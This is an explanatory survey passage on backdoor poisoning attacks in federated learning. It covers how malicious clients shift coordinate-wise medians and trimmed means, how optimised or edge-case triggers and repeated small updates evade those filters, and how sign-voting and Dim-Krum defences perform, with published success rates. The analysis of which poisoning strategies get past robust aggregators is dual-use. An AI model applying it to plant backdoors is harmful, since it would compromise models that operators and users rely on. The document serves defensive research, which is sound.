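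Choudhary, Kolluri and Saxena (2023), in *Attacking Byzantine Robust Aggregation in High Dimensions*, use this argument to classify the median and the trimmed mean as weak rules. They allow the honest values to follow any distribution with limited variance, in which case the worst shift per parameter is proportional to $\sqrt{e}$ and the total to $\sqrt{e\,d}$. For normally distributed values the shift per parameter is smaller, but it still accumulates. Chen, Gao and Ren (2015), in *Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation under Huber's Contamination Model*, prove that the squared error of the coordinate-wise median can reach the order of

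$$d\,\max\!\left(\frac{1}{n},\, e^2\right)$$

when the spread is 1. This is a lower bound on the worst case, so the growth with $d$ is a property of the rule and not of a loose proof.

Another generalisation of the median, due to the statistician John Tukey, avoids part of this growth. It is a point that lies deep among the updates in every direction, not only along each coordinate. Its squared error is at most of the order of $\max(d/n,\, e^2)$, so the part due to malicious clients no longer grows with the number of parameters. But nobody knows how to compute it efficiently for large $d$, and the theorem requires far more updates than parameters, whereas a server might have 50 clients and a million parameters. The term $d/n$ is then 20,000, and even the average of 50 honest updates typically lies about 141$s$ from the average that infinitely many honest clients would give.

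#### Distance compared with direction

With a million parameters and a spread of $s$ in each, a single honest update typically lies 1,000$s$ from the honest mean. The attacker's shift of 320$s$ is only 32% of that distance, and the percentage would be the same in a model a hundred times larger.

Bolatov and colleagues use this kind of relative measure. They call a rule robust with coefficient $\kappa$ if its distance from the honest mean is at most $\kappa$ times the average distance of the honest updates from that mean. For the geometric median they obtain a coefficient that doesn't depend on $d$. For the coordinate-wise median, with $B$ malicious workers out of $n$, they obtain

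$$\kappa = 2\sqrt{d}\left(1 + \frac{B}{n-2B}\right)$$

and describe the factor $\sqrt{d}$ as a known limitation of coordinate-wise rules. But this is only an upper bound, and the factor comes from a step in the proof that converts between two ways of measuring length. A more direct step removes it. Let $u_i$ be the vector of absolute differences between honest update $i$ and the honest mean, and let $\kappa_1$ be the coefficient for a single parameter. The error in each parameter is at most $\kappa_1$ times the average of the $u_i$ in that parameter. For $G$ honest updates, it follows that

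$$\|\text{error}\| \;\leq\; \kappa_1 \left\|\frac{1}{G}\sum_i u_i\right\| \;\leq\; \frac{\kappa_1}{G}\sum_i \|u_i\|$$

because an average of vectors is never longer than the vectors are on average. The coefficient for the whole model is then the same as for one parameter. The absolute error does grow with $\sqrt{d}$ when each parameter has a similar spread, but so does the disagreement among honest clients.

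The attacker's advantage comes from choosing the direction of the change. In the earlier example with a million equally sensitive parameters, changes with well-chosen signs had about a thousand times the effect of random changes of the same length. The attacker's shift of 0.32$s$ per parameter is about a third as long as an honest update's random deviation, but by the same first-order sum it has about 320 times the effect on the triggered score.

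Small shifts can lower accuracy even without a carefully chosen direction. In one experiment, Baruch and colleagues added half a standard deviation to every parameter from every worker and used no filter. Accuracy fell from 59.6% to 28.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 96.1% to 89.0% on digits.

Shifts in a constant direction also add up over time. With 50 honest clients, the median varies randomly by about 0.18$s$ per round. These random errors partly cancel, so over 100 rounds they add up to roughly 1.8$s$. If 10% of a large group of clients shift the median by 0.14$s$ in the same direction every round, the total after 100 rounds is 14$s$, unless honest training counteracts it.

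#### Checking groups of parameters

Other rules find the direction in which the updates vary most and remove the outliers along it. In theory, their worst-case error doesn't grow with $d$, because many small changes in a common direction stand out along it even if each one looks normal. But finding that direction exactly takes time proportional to $d^3$, which is too slow for a model with millions of parameters. Practical versions therefore divide the parameters into small groups and filter each group separately.

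Choudhary, Kolluri and Saxena designed an attack against this compromise. It causes nearly the largest possible error in every group, and the errors add up across groups just as they do across single parameters. When the attacker controlled 20% of the updates, accuracy fell in several cases from over 80% to below 10%, while earlier attacks on the same rules had lowered it by less than five points. They designed the attack to make the model useless and tested only that, though they believe the main ideas would carry over to backdoors.

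### When honest clients barely push back

The honest mean is the point from which shifts are measured, and its size also measures how strongly honest training resists the attacker. This resistance is weak in the flat regions that Wang and colleagues describe in their work on an invariant aggregator. They define a flat region as a connected set of parameter values around a minimum of a client's error, within which the expected update along certain directions is never longer than some small number $\gamma$.

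Honest clients estimate their updates from limited data, so each value they send is the expected one plus noise. The noise rarely changes the sign of a large expected value, but it often flips the sign of one close to zero, and many honest clients then vote for the attacker's direction by accident. Wang and colleagues use Chebyshev's inequality to relate the size of the expected value to the chance of a flip. The probability that noise with standard deviation $s$ exceeds $\gamma$ is at most $s^2/\gamma^2$, which rises as $\gamma$ falls. This upper bound doesn't prove that flips are common, but if the noise is normally distributed, the share of flipped values approaches one half as the expected value approaches zero.

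In an invented example with seven clients, two malicious values are enough to make the median negative. The five honest clients would increase a parameter slightly on average, but noise has made two of their values negative. The two malicious clients also send negative values, so four of the seven values are negative and the median is too.

| | Values or result |
|---|---|
| Honest clients | 0.3, 0.2, 0.1, −0.1, −0.2 |
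| Malicious clients | −0.1, −0.1 |
| Honest mean | +0.06 |
| Average of all seven | +0.01 |
| Median | −0.1 |
| Trimmed mean, dropping two at each end | −0.03 |

The malicious values are no larger than the honest ones. Averaging keeps the honest direction, though only just, while both filters reverse it.

The shift limit shows when this can happen in a larger group. If 20 of 100 clients are malicious and the honest values have a mean of 0.1$s$, noise makes about 37 of the 80 honest values negative. The malicious clients also send negative values, so about 57 of the 100 values are negative, and so is the median. If the honest mean is 0.32$s$, about 30 honest values are negative, and the 100 values are split evenly between negative and positive. If the mean is $s$, only about 13 honest values are negative, and the median stays positive.

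If a fifth of the clients are malicious, they can therefore reverse the sign of the median whenever the honest mean is less than 0.32$s$. If the honest mean is 0.1$s$, they can push the median as low as −0.22$s$ by each sending exactly that value. To get the same result under averaging, each would have to send −1.5$s$.

The attacker can keep pushing the parameter in this way until the honest clients' mean push in the opposite direction rises above 0.32$s$. In a region where $\gamma$ is smaller than 0.32$s$, this never happens. Edge-case triggers help the attacker by making such regions flatter.

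Wang and colleagues also analyse the trimmed mean. If the rule drops exactly as many values from each end as there are malicious clients, and no honest value has the wrong sign, every value it keeps has the right sign. If even one honest value is flipped, a value with the wrong sign can survive. Trimming more values allows for some flips, but not for the many that occur when the expected value is close to zero. They still rank the trimmed mean above averaging, because they consider an attacker who can send arbitrarily large values and so control the average. Against small malicious values, as in the seven-client example, averaging can do better.

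An attacker can shift a parameter further despite the filter when the honest clients' updates to it are noisy and have a small mean. Honest updates to a rare word's vector have a small mean but little noise, so the median still protects that vector.

Reducing the noise would leave the attacker less room. Wang and colleagues suggest estimating the updates more accurately for their own defence, which masks parameters where too few clients agree on the sign. Larger samples on each client can reduce noise from limited data, but they don't reduce lasting differences between clients, which may account for much of $s$ in federated learning.

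## What happens when the median and trimmed mean are tested against backdoors?

Published results range from almost complete removal of the backdoor to no effect, and in a few tests the backdoor succeeded more often under the filter than under plain averaging. The median and the trimmed mean worked best against enlarged updates and against most attackers who took part only a few times. They usually failed when malicious clients kept sending updates of ordinary size or when the attacker had carefully optimised the trigger.

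### Earlier results

Three papers from 2020 to 2024 compared their own defences with the median or the trimmed mean. Ozdayi and colleagues found that their plus-sign backdoor in a classifier of clothing pictures (Fashion-MNIST) succeeded 100% of the time under both the median and averaging. On Federated EMNIST, a collection of handwriting grouped by writer, its success rate under the median was 82.3%, compared with 21.1% when nobody attacked. The Dim-Krum paper reports an average success rate of 82% under the median on text tasks, compared with 94% under averaging.

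Wang, Koyejo and colleagues found that the trimmed mean cut the attack success rate from 72% to 51% on CIFAR-10 but raised it from 44% to 64% on Twitter data.

### Set-ups of the newer tests

Five studies from 2025 and 2026 describe their tests in enough detail to compare.

- Dao and colleagues attacked models that had already finished training: a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with 10 of 100 clients in each round, and a small image network on the handwriting data, with 30 of 3,550 clients in each round. A tenth of all clients were malicious and attacked whenever the server selected them, for 300 rounds. The basic trigger was a small fixed patch.
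- Tijani, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *LIBRA*, trained three image networks for 100 rounds on evenly distributed data. Each round had ten clients, exactly two of them malicious. The trigger was one pixel or nine.
- Aljumaily, Allami and colleagues (2026), in *PVBRF-ID*, trained a detector of network attacks for ten simulated oilfield sites with heterogeneous data. All ten sites took part in each of 30 rounds, and two were malicious. The trigger set three features of a traffic record to a fixed value, so that the model would classify an attack as normal traffic.
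- *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* has one malicious client among four or six, over 50 rounds. An unusually low reading from one temperature sensor makes an engine close to failure look healthy.
- Qin, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *DOPA*, attacked a trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 50 rounds, with 10 of 100 clients in each round. They compared three attacks, using between one and ten malicious clients.

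The three attacks in the last study are Neurotoxin, A3FL and DOPA. Neurotoxin avoids the parameters that honest clients change most. The other two optimise the trigger. A3FL adjusts it to suit the current shared model, while DOPA, which Qin and colleagues propose, adjusts it to suit several copies of that model, each trained a little differently to imitate the variety among honest clients.

A sixth study, *When Does Trust Help?* (Tusar and Sazid, 2026), also concerns the detection of network attacks. It lists the trimmed mean among its baselines but gives no success rate for it. Its results for other rules still help show how much the trigger matters.

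### The main figures

The table shows attack success rates in percent.

| Test | Averaging | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozdayi and colleagues, clothing pictures | 100 | – | 100 |
| Dim-Krum paper, average of text tasks | 94 | – | 82 |
| Wang, Koyejo and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 72 | 51 | – |
| Wang, Koyejo and colleagues, Twitter | 44 | 64 | – |
| Aljumaily and colleagues, network traffic | 100 | 5.4 | – |
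| Aircraft-engine study, four clients | 94.9 | 49.8 | 49.8 |
| Aircraft-engine study, six clients | 45.8 | 18.2 | 11.6 |
| Aircraft-engine study, four clients, harder data | 99.9 | 92.6 | 92.6 |
| Tijani and colleagues, one pixel, clothing pictures | 94.0 | 87.8 | 85.8 |
| Tijani and colleagues, one pixel, CIFAR-10, largest network | 99.9 | 99.8 | 95.6 |
| Dao and colleagues, CIFAR-10, repeated attack | 58.2 | 82.6 | 59.5 |
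| Dao and colleagues, handwriting, repeated attack | 65.2 | 85.6 | 26.4 |
| Dao and colleagues, CIFAR-10, single enlarged attack | 99.4 | 0.8 | 49.8 |
| Dao and colleagues, handwriting, single enlarged attack | 87.6 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Qin and colleagues, Neurotoxin, ten malicious clients | 63.5 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| Qin and colleagues, A3FL, one malicious client | 99.2 | 23.2 | 13.4 |
| Qin and colleagues, A3FL, five malicious clients | 100 | 87.0 | 46.0 |
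| Qin and colleagues, DOPA, one malicious client | 100 | 100 | 99.9 |

Small differences in this table mean little. The 49.8% in the aircraft-engine study is an average of five runs with a standard deviation of 22 percentage points. One of Tusar and Sazid's averages rose from 36% to 48% when they went from three runs to six.

The measured attack success rate also depends on which training round a study reports. The aircraft-engine study reports the round with the best score on clean test data. In a related test, where each client kept part of the model private, the attack success rate on honest clients' models was 14% in a run whose best round was the 11th and 100% in a run whose best round was the 45th. The choice of round may also explain some of the variation behind the 49.8%.

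### Enlarged updates and ordinary ones

Dao and colleagues ran the clearest comparison between the two styles of attack. When malicious clients attacked once with updates enlarged for model replacement, the trimmed mean cut the success rate to below 1% on both datasets. When they instead sent updates of ordinary size every time the server selected them, the success rates under the trimmed mean were 82.6% and 85.6%.

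Dao and colleagues attribute the difference to the size of the updates. In the repeated attack, each client poisons fewer than a third of its examples, so its update differs only subtly from an honest client's. This explanation fits the limits on how far extreme values can move a median or trimmed mean. However, the two attacks also differed in length, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of scaling.

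Aljumaily and colleagues tripled the size of the malicious updates and changed nothing else. The backdoor's success rate under the trimmed mean was 5.6%, compared with 5.4% before. The filter had already removed nearly all of the backdoor, so this shows only that enlarging the updates didn't restore it.

The enlarged attack on CIFAR-10 succeeded 49.8% of the time against the median but only 0.8% of the time against the trimmed mean. This is puzzling, because extreme values from a minority of clients should move the median no further than the trimmed mean. Dao and colleagues do not explain the gap.

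### How often the attacker takes part

When Qin and colleagues raised the number of malicious clients in the A3FL attack from one to five, its success rate rose from 13.4% to 46.0% under the median and from 23.2% to 87.0% under the trimmed mean. Under averaging, the attack almost always succeeded with either number of malicious clients.

The extra clients mainly gave the attacker more rounds in which to act. With ten clients drawn from 100, a single malicious client takes part in about 5 of the 50 rounds. With five malicious clients, at least one takes part in about 21 rounds, but two or more take part in only about four. So in most attack rounds, only one of the ten clients was malicious, a share that a median can easily resist. The backdoor probably grew because the attacker could repeat small changes more often.

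A longer attack probably helps for the same reason, but the evidence comes from comparing different studies. Dao and colleagues ran A3FL with ten malicious clients for 300 rounds, so at least one of them would have been present in about 200 rounds. It reached 98.9% under the median and 100% under the trimmed mean. But the two studies may not have run the same attack. Dao and colleagues found that the official A3FL code allowed trigger pixels with values that no real image can have, and that the attack became much weaker when they corrected this.

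In the same 50-round test, Neurotoxin with ten malicious clients succeeded 63.5% of the time under averaging but only about 1% of the time under either the median or the trimmed mean. This is roughly what one would expect if honest clients hardly move the parameters Neurotoxin uses, but the short attack may also be responsible. Qin and colleagues say that Neurotoxin needs more time, and that with a longer attack it performed much as the original paper had reported. Their main comparison doesn't include an ordinary fixed-trigger attack of the same length, so it can't separate the effect of the choice of parameters from the effect of the attack's length.

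A backdoor attack can fail against the trimmed mean even when malicious clients participate in every round. Aljumaily and colleagues and Tijani and colleagues both had two malicious clients among ten in every round, but the trimmed mean nearly eliminated the backdoor in Aljumaily and colleagues' study and hardly affected it in Tijani and colleagues'. Tijani and colleagues dropped the four highest and four lowest values for each parameter, twice as many at each end as there were malicious clients, so too little trimming doesn't explain their result. Their attack lasted 100 rounds instead of 30, which may explain part of the difference, but the data, model and trigger were different too.

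The aircraft-engine study varied the number of clients while keeping one of them malicious. Going from four clients to six reduced the malicious share from 25% to 17%, and the attack's success rate fell under every rule, by about half under averaging and about three quarters under the median. The study attributes the drop to dilution by more honest clients, which is plausible, but it didn't vary the malicious share separately from the number of clients.

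With six clients, the median and the trimmed mean are no longer the same. The trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest values and averages the other four, while the median averages only the middle two. The median let through somewhat less of the backdoor.

### The trigger

The type of trigger made a large difference even when the clients, data and filter stayed the same. Dao and colleagues tried five types on the handwriting data, and four worked. Besides the fixed patch, they used edge cases, A3FL and IBA, which trains a second network to generate the trigger.

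| Trigger, handwriting data | Averaging | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed patch | 65.2% | 85.6% | 26.4% |
| Edge cases | 91.6% | 93.0% | 88.5% |
| A3FL | 60.1% | 86.2% | 53.7% |
| IBA | 97.6% | 99.9% | 99.8% |

The median cut the fixed patch's success rate by more than half but had almost no effect on edge cases or IBA. The fifth type, a patch split among the malicious clients, failed under every rule on this dataset, including averaging, so its failure can't be credited to the filters. On CIFAR-10, the split patch's success rate was 37.8% under averaging, 42.3% under the trimmed mean and 16.2% under the median.

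#### Triggers that need little help from the model

An optimised trigger can work before anyone has poisoned the model. Dao and colleagues measured success rates of up to 60% on CIFAR-10 without poisoning, apparently because the optimised pattern resembles features of the target class. Such a trigger is partly an adversarial example, and filtering updates cannot remove that part of its effect because no update caused it.

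This may also explain DOPA's 99.9% under the median, which would otherwise be surprising for a single client that takes part in about five rounds. The same explanation would fit Qin and colleagues' report that the attack kept working for up to 1,200 rounds under the trimmed mean, although the attacker was active only in the first 50. Testing the finished trigger on an unpoisoned model would show how much the malicious updates contributed.

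#### Opposition from honest clients

Tijani and colleagues also tested attacks without a trigger, and the filters worked much better against these. In one, malicious clients relabeled ordinary images from four classes. The attack succeeded on 63% to 65% of the affected images under averaging, but on 11% to 21% under the median and the trimmed mean. The pixel triggers kept success rates of 86% to almost 100% with the same networks and share of malicious clients.

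The experiment shows a difference between the two kinds of attack but doesn't explain it. A likely cause is that honest clients hold correctly labeled images of the four classes, so their updates oppose the relabeling. They hold no images with the pixel trigger, so little in their training opposes the backdoor. Edge-case attacks have the same advantage, which would explain why they succeed against the median on handwriting.

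#### Where the trigger enters the network

The trimmed mean's success on oilfield traffic may depend on which inputs the attacker chose. Aljumaily and colleagues picked the three features with the weakest relation to the classes as the trigger. Each input feature has 24 weights of its own in that network, so the three trigger features account for 72 of the model's 2,319 parameters. Honest training probably changes these 72 weights very little, so large malicious changes to them would stand out, like changes to the vector of a rare word.

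An image network applies the same weights across the whole picture, so the weights that detect a trigger in one corner also process ordinary images, and honest clients keep changing them. This would make malicious changes harder to pick out. The aircraft-engine trigger is similar because it uses a sensor that the model already relies on heavily to recognise faults, and the filters removed only about half of that backdoor. These explanations are inferences from the designs. Aljumaily and colleagues did not repeat their test with a trigger on more informative features.

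Model size may also explain some of the differences, since a small network gives an attacker fewer parameters over which to spread small changes. It can't explain all of them, because the clothing classifier that Tijani and colleagues used and the aircraft-engine model are nearly the same size (29,130 and 30,018 parameters), yet the median left a backdoor success rate of at least 86% in the first and 50% in the second.

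#### The strength of the trigger

Tusar and Sazid varied the strength of a trigger that adds a fixed amount to several features of a traffic record. At a strength of 0.5, the backdoor succeeded 40% of the time under averaging and 23% under FLTrust. At a strength of 2 or more, it succeeded almost every time under both.

A stronger trigger sends a larger signal through the same weights, so the attacker can get the same effect with smaller changes to the weights. It should therefore also help against the median and the trimmed mean, but Tusar and Sazid didn't report a test of this. Their results also varied with the data. Under FLTrust, a strong trigger succeeded about 93% of the time on one network traffic dataset and 59% on another, although it succeeded at least 95% of the time on both under averaging.

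### Heterogeneous data

When honest clients' updates differ more, an attacker should have more room to move each parameter. The tests don't confirm this clearly, because heterogeneous data also affect the attacker.

Qin and colleagues compared mildly heterogeneous data with extremely heterogeneous data, where most clients had images from only a few classes. With the extremely heterogeneous data, the success rate of A3FL with one malicious client fell from 13.4% to 1.3% under the median. It also fell from 99.2% to 17.0% under averaging, so the median wasn't the main reason. The malicious client's data probably covered too few classes to produce a good trigger. DOPA was less sensitive to the change. Its success rate fell to 76.3% under the median and stayed at almost 100% under the trimmed mean.

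Tijani and colleagues show that a backdoor can get past these filters even when all clients draw data from the same distribution. In their tests, neither filter stopped either pixel trigger.

In the aircraft-engine study, the filters were almost useless when the data came from six operating conditions instead of one, and the attack's success rate was 92.6%. The study attributes this to the harder task. Noisier honest updates would also weaken the filters, but the study doesn't report how much the updates varied.

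Krum did better in most of these tests. It cut the success rate of the aircraft-engine backdoor to 6.4% on the easier data and 16.1% on the harder data, and that of the pixel triggers to about 10%, which is chance level for ten classes. On the oilfield traffic, the trimmed mean did better than Multi-Krum, which kept seven of the ten updates. The backdoor's average success rate was 5.4% with the trimmed mean and 40% with Multi-Krum. Multi-Krum removed the backdoor almost completely in five of the ten runs and did not weaken it at all in the other five.

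Heterogeneous data may explain this split. Without any attack, Multi-Krum accepted updates from the sites with the most typical data 94% of the time, but from the sites with the most unusual data only 41% of the time. It could therefore have kept a malicious site with fairly typical data while excluding honest sites with unusual data.

### When the filter does worse than averaging

The trimmed mean made the fixed-patch backdoor more successful in both of the repeated attacks by Dao and colleagues. On CIFAR-10, its success rate rose from 58.2% to 82.6%. *A Little Is Enough* found the same effect, but its malicious clients all sent identical small values. Dao and colleagues gave each malicious client different data and didn't have the clients match their updates, so identical values don't readily explain their result.

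The server's step size may be a better explanation. Dao and colleagues found that, under averaging, larger steps made a backdoor more successful during the attack but also made it disappear sooner afterwards. Compared with averaging, the trimmed mean had the same two effects. On CIFAR-10, the backdoor's success rate stayed above 50% for 263 rounds after the attack under averaging, but for only 20 rounds under the trimmed mean and 6 under the median.

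Dao and colleagues set the step size to 0.1 for every rule that has such a setting. If they applied the trimmed mean and the median without a step size, those rules took steps ten times as large, and the comparison with averaging partly reflects that difference. A test with equal step sizes would show how the rules compare without it.

Larger steps would also explain why the backdoor's success rate under the median varied so much from round to round. Its mean over the last 30 rounds of the attack was 59.5%, but it peaked at 90.9%, while the rate under averaging never went above 70.5%. An operator who stopped training near a peak could end up with a much stronger backdoor than the 59.5% mean suggests.

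### The cost in ordinary accuracy

Even where the median weakens a backdoor, it can make the model much less accurate on clean data. On the handwriting data, the median cut the success of the fixed patch from 65.2% to 26.4%. But when Dao and colleagues trained the handwriting model from scratch without an attacker, its clean accuracy was 74.8% under averaging, 70.8% under the trimmed mean and 54.1% under the median. The other studies found much smaller effects on clean data, and in the aircraft-engine study the filters hardly changed the error.

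A software detail may account for some of the clean accuracy lost under the median in the tests by Tijani and colleagues. With ten clients, dropping the four highest and four lowest values leaves the middle two, so their trimmed mean should equal the median. Yet on CIFAR-10, with the mid-sized network and the one-pixel trigger, the trimmed mean gave 81.9% clean accuracy and a 98.7% attack success rate, while the median gave 78.2% and 90.0%.

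They wrote their code in PyTorch, whose built-in median function returns the lower of the two middle values instead of their average. If they used that function, it pushed every parameter slightly downward in every round. For ten normally distributed values, the push averages 0.12 standard deviations, nearly as much as the largest shift that malicious clients could cause if they made up a tenth of a large group.

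## Can signs or selected parameters reveal what the median misses?

The median and the trimmed mean return a value for every parameter, however much the clients disagree about it, so when clients are almost evenly divided, malicious ones can change the result without sending unusual values. Some defences therefore count how many clients agree on the sign of a change, which is whether the parameter should increase or decrease. Others look for the parameters where a backdoor should be most noticeable, and use them to reject whole updates.

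### Voting on the direction of a change

The simplest way to use signs is a majority vote. The server counts only whether each client's value for a parameter is positive or negative, then moves the parameter by a fixed step in the direction most clients chose. A malicious client gains nothing by sending a huge value, but a vote of 51 to 49 moves the parameter as far as a unanimous one. Under majority voting, the backdoor tested by Ozdayi and colleagues still succeeded on 100% of clothing pictures stamped with a plus sign. In tests by Wang, Koyejo and colleagues, majority voting stopped an edge-case backdoor on CIFAR-10, but clean accuracy was only 30%. On Twitter data, the backdoor succeeded 75% of the time under majority voting, compared with 44% under plain averaging.

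The robust learning rate, a defence by Ozdayi and colleagues, requires a clear margin. Honest updates push the model toward parameters that work well on ordinary data, while malicious updates push it toward parameters that also respond to the trigger. The defence rests on the conjecture that, if these are different points, the two groups of updates will most likely move at least some parameters in opposite directions.

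The server averages the updates as usual and then checks the vote for each parameter. With $\bar\Delta_j$ as the average change to parameter $j$ and $\theta$ as the required margin, the step is

$$\begin{cases} +\eta\,\bar\Delta_j & \text{if } \big|\sum_k \operatorname{sgn}(\Delta_{k,j})\big| \geq \theta \\ -\eta\,\bar\Delta_j & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $\operatorname{sgn}$ is 1 for a positive value, −1 for a negative one and 0 for zero. With ten clients and a threshold of 4, the rule works as follows.

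| Vote | Margin | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 8 to 2 | 6 | Kept |
| 7 to 3 | 4 | Kept |
| 6 to 4 | 2 | Reversed |

The server reverses the step because malicious clients may have decided a close vote. In the 6–4 case, eight honest clients could have split evenly, leaving two malicious clients to decide the result. Reversing the step then makes the model worse at what those two were training it to do. But the rule doesn't identify malicious clients, so it reverses every close vote, even when all ten clients are honest.

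Two cases limit the choice of the threshold $\theta$. Suppose $m$ of $n$ clients are malicious. If the honest clients are evenly split, the malicious ones can create a margin of $m$, so $\theta$ has to be larger than $m$. If the honest clients all agree and the malicious ones oppose them, the margin is $n - 2m$, and a $\theta$ larger than that would reverse a step that every honest client supports. Both conditions can hold only if fewer than a third of the clients are malicious.

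#### Results and the parameter experiment

On the clothing pictures, the robust learning rate cut the backdoor's success rate from 100% to 0%, while clean accuracy fell from 93.4% to 92.9%. On CIFAR-10, it cut the success rate from 88.6% to 9.0%, close to the 6.6% that Ozdayi and colleagues measured without an attack. They also tested other triggers on the clothing pictures, with various amounts of clipping and noise. With a copyright logo, the success rate stayed below 10% in 15 of 16 settings but reached 98.7% in the other, which may be a misprint or a single failed run.

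To test the conjecture, they estimated after each round which 100 parameters most influenced the attacker's label for stamped images, and which 100 most influenced the correct label. They then tracked which label the server's steps favoured. Under plain averaging, the malicious clients soon had the greater net influence. With the robust learning rate, the honest clients did, and the backdoor failed. This fits the conjecture, though the experiment covers at most 200 of about 1.2 million parameters in any round, and the measure tracked the backdoor's strength only loosely.

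Reversing steps also slows training, so Ozdayi and colleagues suggest training with plain averaging first and switching the defence on late. On the clothing pictures, the backdoor's success rate was 100% when they switched at round 41 and 0% by round 124. Late switching was less reliable on heterogeneous handwriting data, where the success rate fell from 99% to 2% but climbed back to 45% by round 500. Raising the threshold from 7 to 8 kept the success rate down to 1.4%, but clean accuracy fell from above 97% at the switch to 93.4% at the end.

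A higher share of malicious clients requires a higher threshold, which lowers accuracy further. With 40 clients on the clothing pictures, 16 of them malicious, a threshold of 20 still removed the backdoor, but clean accuracy was 82.5% instead of 92.7%. The malicious clients in this test didn't try to reverse steps that all the honest clients agreed on, but they could have, because a 24–16 vote has a margin of only 8, which is below the threshold.

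#### When reversing a step helps the attacker

The robust learning rate did much worse when Wang, Koyejo and colleagues tested it against edge-case triggers. The backdoor succeeded 45.0% of the time on CIFAR-10, compared with 71.7% under averaging, and the defence made no real difference on Twitter data. Training on honest clients' data does little to counteract an edge-case backdoor, so their votes contain less of the disagreement that the conjecture assumes.

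Wang and colleagues also object that reversal can help the attacker. In the earlier example with seven clients, the vote went 4 to 3 in the attackers' direction, but the average stayed slightly positive at +0.01. With any threshold above 1, the robust learning rate reverses this to −0.01, the direction the attackers wanted.

### Leaving disputed parameters alone

Wang and colleagues avoid this problem by not changing a disputed parameter at all. Their invariant aggregator first checks the vote and then takes the trimmed mean:

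$$\text{result}_j = \begin{cases} \text{trimmed mean}_j & \text{if } \frac{1}{n}\big|\sum_k \operatorname{sgn}(\Delta_{k,j})\big| > \tau \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

On CIFAR-10 they used $\tau = 0.2$ with 20 clients per round, so a 13–7 vote passed and a 12–8 vote did not.

The sign check has to be combined with the trimmed mean because a vote ignores the size of the values. If nine honest clients send +1 and one malicious client sends −20, the vote is 9 to 1 for the positive sign, but the average is −1.1. Dropping the highest and lowest values brings the average back to +1. The trimmed mean alone isn't enough either, because it can follow the attacker when honest clients disagree, as in the seven-client example. Wang and colleagues tested each part alone, and the table gives the attack success rates.

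| Defence | CIFAR-10 | Twitter | Phishing emails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 71.7% | 44.0% | 99.9% |
| Robust learning rate | 45.0% | 44.7% | 99.9% |
| Sign check, then averaging | 65.5% | 49.3% | 99.9% |
| Trimmed mean | 51.2% | 64.0% | 99.9% |
| Invariant aggregator | 0.1% | 29.6% | 0.0% |

The combination worked far better than either part on CIFAR-10 and the phishing emails. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 67.7%, almost the same as under averaging. On Twitter, clean accuracy fell from 72.2% to 68.7%, and the backdoor's success rate was still about 20 points above the 9.5% measured without an attack. Wang and colleagues suspect this is because sentiment depends on whole sentences, which leaves fewer patterns that all clients share.

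#### What the theorem assumes

The theorem for a single parameter assumes that every honest client would, on average, move the parameter in the same direction, and that the attacker wants to move it the other way. Random noise gives some honest values the wrong sign. The share of values trimmed from each end, $\alpha$, must be at least the share of malicious clients, and $\tau$ must equal $1 - 2\alpha$.

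The paper then counts how many honest values noise must flip to the wrong sign before the attacker can succeed. With 20 clients, four of them malicious, and a quarter of the values trimmed from each end, two flipped honest values are enough for a value with the wrong sign to survive trimming. For the attacker's direction to pass the sign check as well, noise must flip 12 of the 16 honest values. The counts are sound, but the paper derives incorrect probabilities from them. Its printed sums leave out the number of ways the flips can occur, and they can exceed 1.

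The theorem also doesn't cover the CIFAR-10 runs, because trimming a quarter of the values from each end requires $\tau = 0.5$ instead of 0.2. At 0.2, nine flipped values are enough. The choice of threshold matters most in flat regions, where honest signs can be nearly random. If the four malicious clients vote together and the 16 honest votes are random, the attacker's direction passes the check about 4% of the time at 0.5 but 40% of the time at 0.2. Since the backdoor still failed, honest clients probably agreed on most of the parameters it needed, or the trimmed mean kept the remaining changes too small to matter.

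A second theorem extends the result to the whole model. It assumes that the attacker's preferred parameters lie outside the region spanned by the honest clients' own best parameters, an assumption that Wang and colleagues checked with only five clients. The theorem also multiplies the probabilities of success for all the parameters, so a ResNet-18, which has 11.7 million, would need a probability of about 0.99999994 for each one to guarantee even a 50% chance of success overall. The theory is therefore more useful for explaining why the sign check improves on the trimmed mean than for guaranteeing that a large model is safe.

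### Rejecting clients by their most divergent parameters

Wang and colleagues also compared one malicious update with one honest update and found that very few parameters accounted for most of the attack. Only 747 of the 11.7 million malicious values were larger than 0.01. They kept the 1,000 largest and replaced the rest with the honest client's values. The modified update pointed in almost the same direction as the honest one (cosine similarity 0.983, where 1 means the same direction), yet the backdoor's progress slowed by only 3.85%. A check on the largest differences between updates might therefore catch an attack that a check on the complete update could easily miss.

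Zhang, Su and Sun (2022), in *Dim-Krum*, build a defence for text models on this idea. For each parameter, they define the relative backdoor strength as

$$r = \frac{|\delta|}{s}$$

where $\delta$ is the average difference between a backdoored value and an honest one, and $s$ is the standard deviation of the honest values. A server that suspects whichever value lies farther from the honest mean will sometimes suspect the honest client. If the values follow a normal distribution, the probability of this error is

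$$2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{r}{\sqrt2}\right)\Phi\!\left(-\frac{r}{\sqrt2}\right)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution below $x$.

| Relative backdoor strength | 0 | 1 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of error | 50% | 36% | 3% |

Combining many parameters helps only if enough of them carry the backdoor. Suppose an attack shifts 100 parameters by $3s$ each in a model with a million parameters, and the noise in each parameter is independent. If the server compares distances over those 100 alone, the chance of suspecting the honest client is at most 0.5%. If it compares distances over all million, noise in the other 999,900 hides most of the difference, and the chance rises to about one in three. Zhang, Su and Sun found a similar problem in real text models. When they measured distance over all parameters, backdoored updates were closer to their neighbours than a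 typical client's update was.

#### How Dim-Krum chooses clients

Dim-Krum works like Multi-Krum but measures distance differently. For each pair of clients, the server averages the differences between their updates over the 0.1% of parameters where they differ most. It then adds up each client's distances to its nearest neighbours, picks the client with the smallest total, and averages that client's update with those of its neighbours. With ten clients, it keeps six updates and drops four. Dim-Krum therefore compares individual parameters but accepts or rejects each update as a whole.

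The server also carries 90% of each client's accumulated total into the next round, so a client that repeatedly looks unusual becomes easier to reject. In every round except the last, the server adds random noise to each parameter, with a standard deviation five times that of the accepted clients' values.

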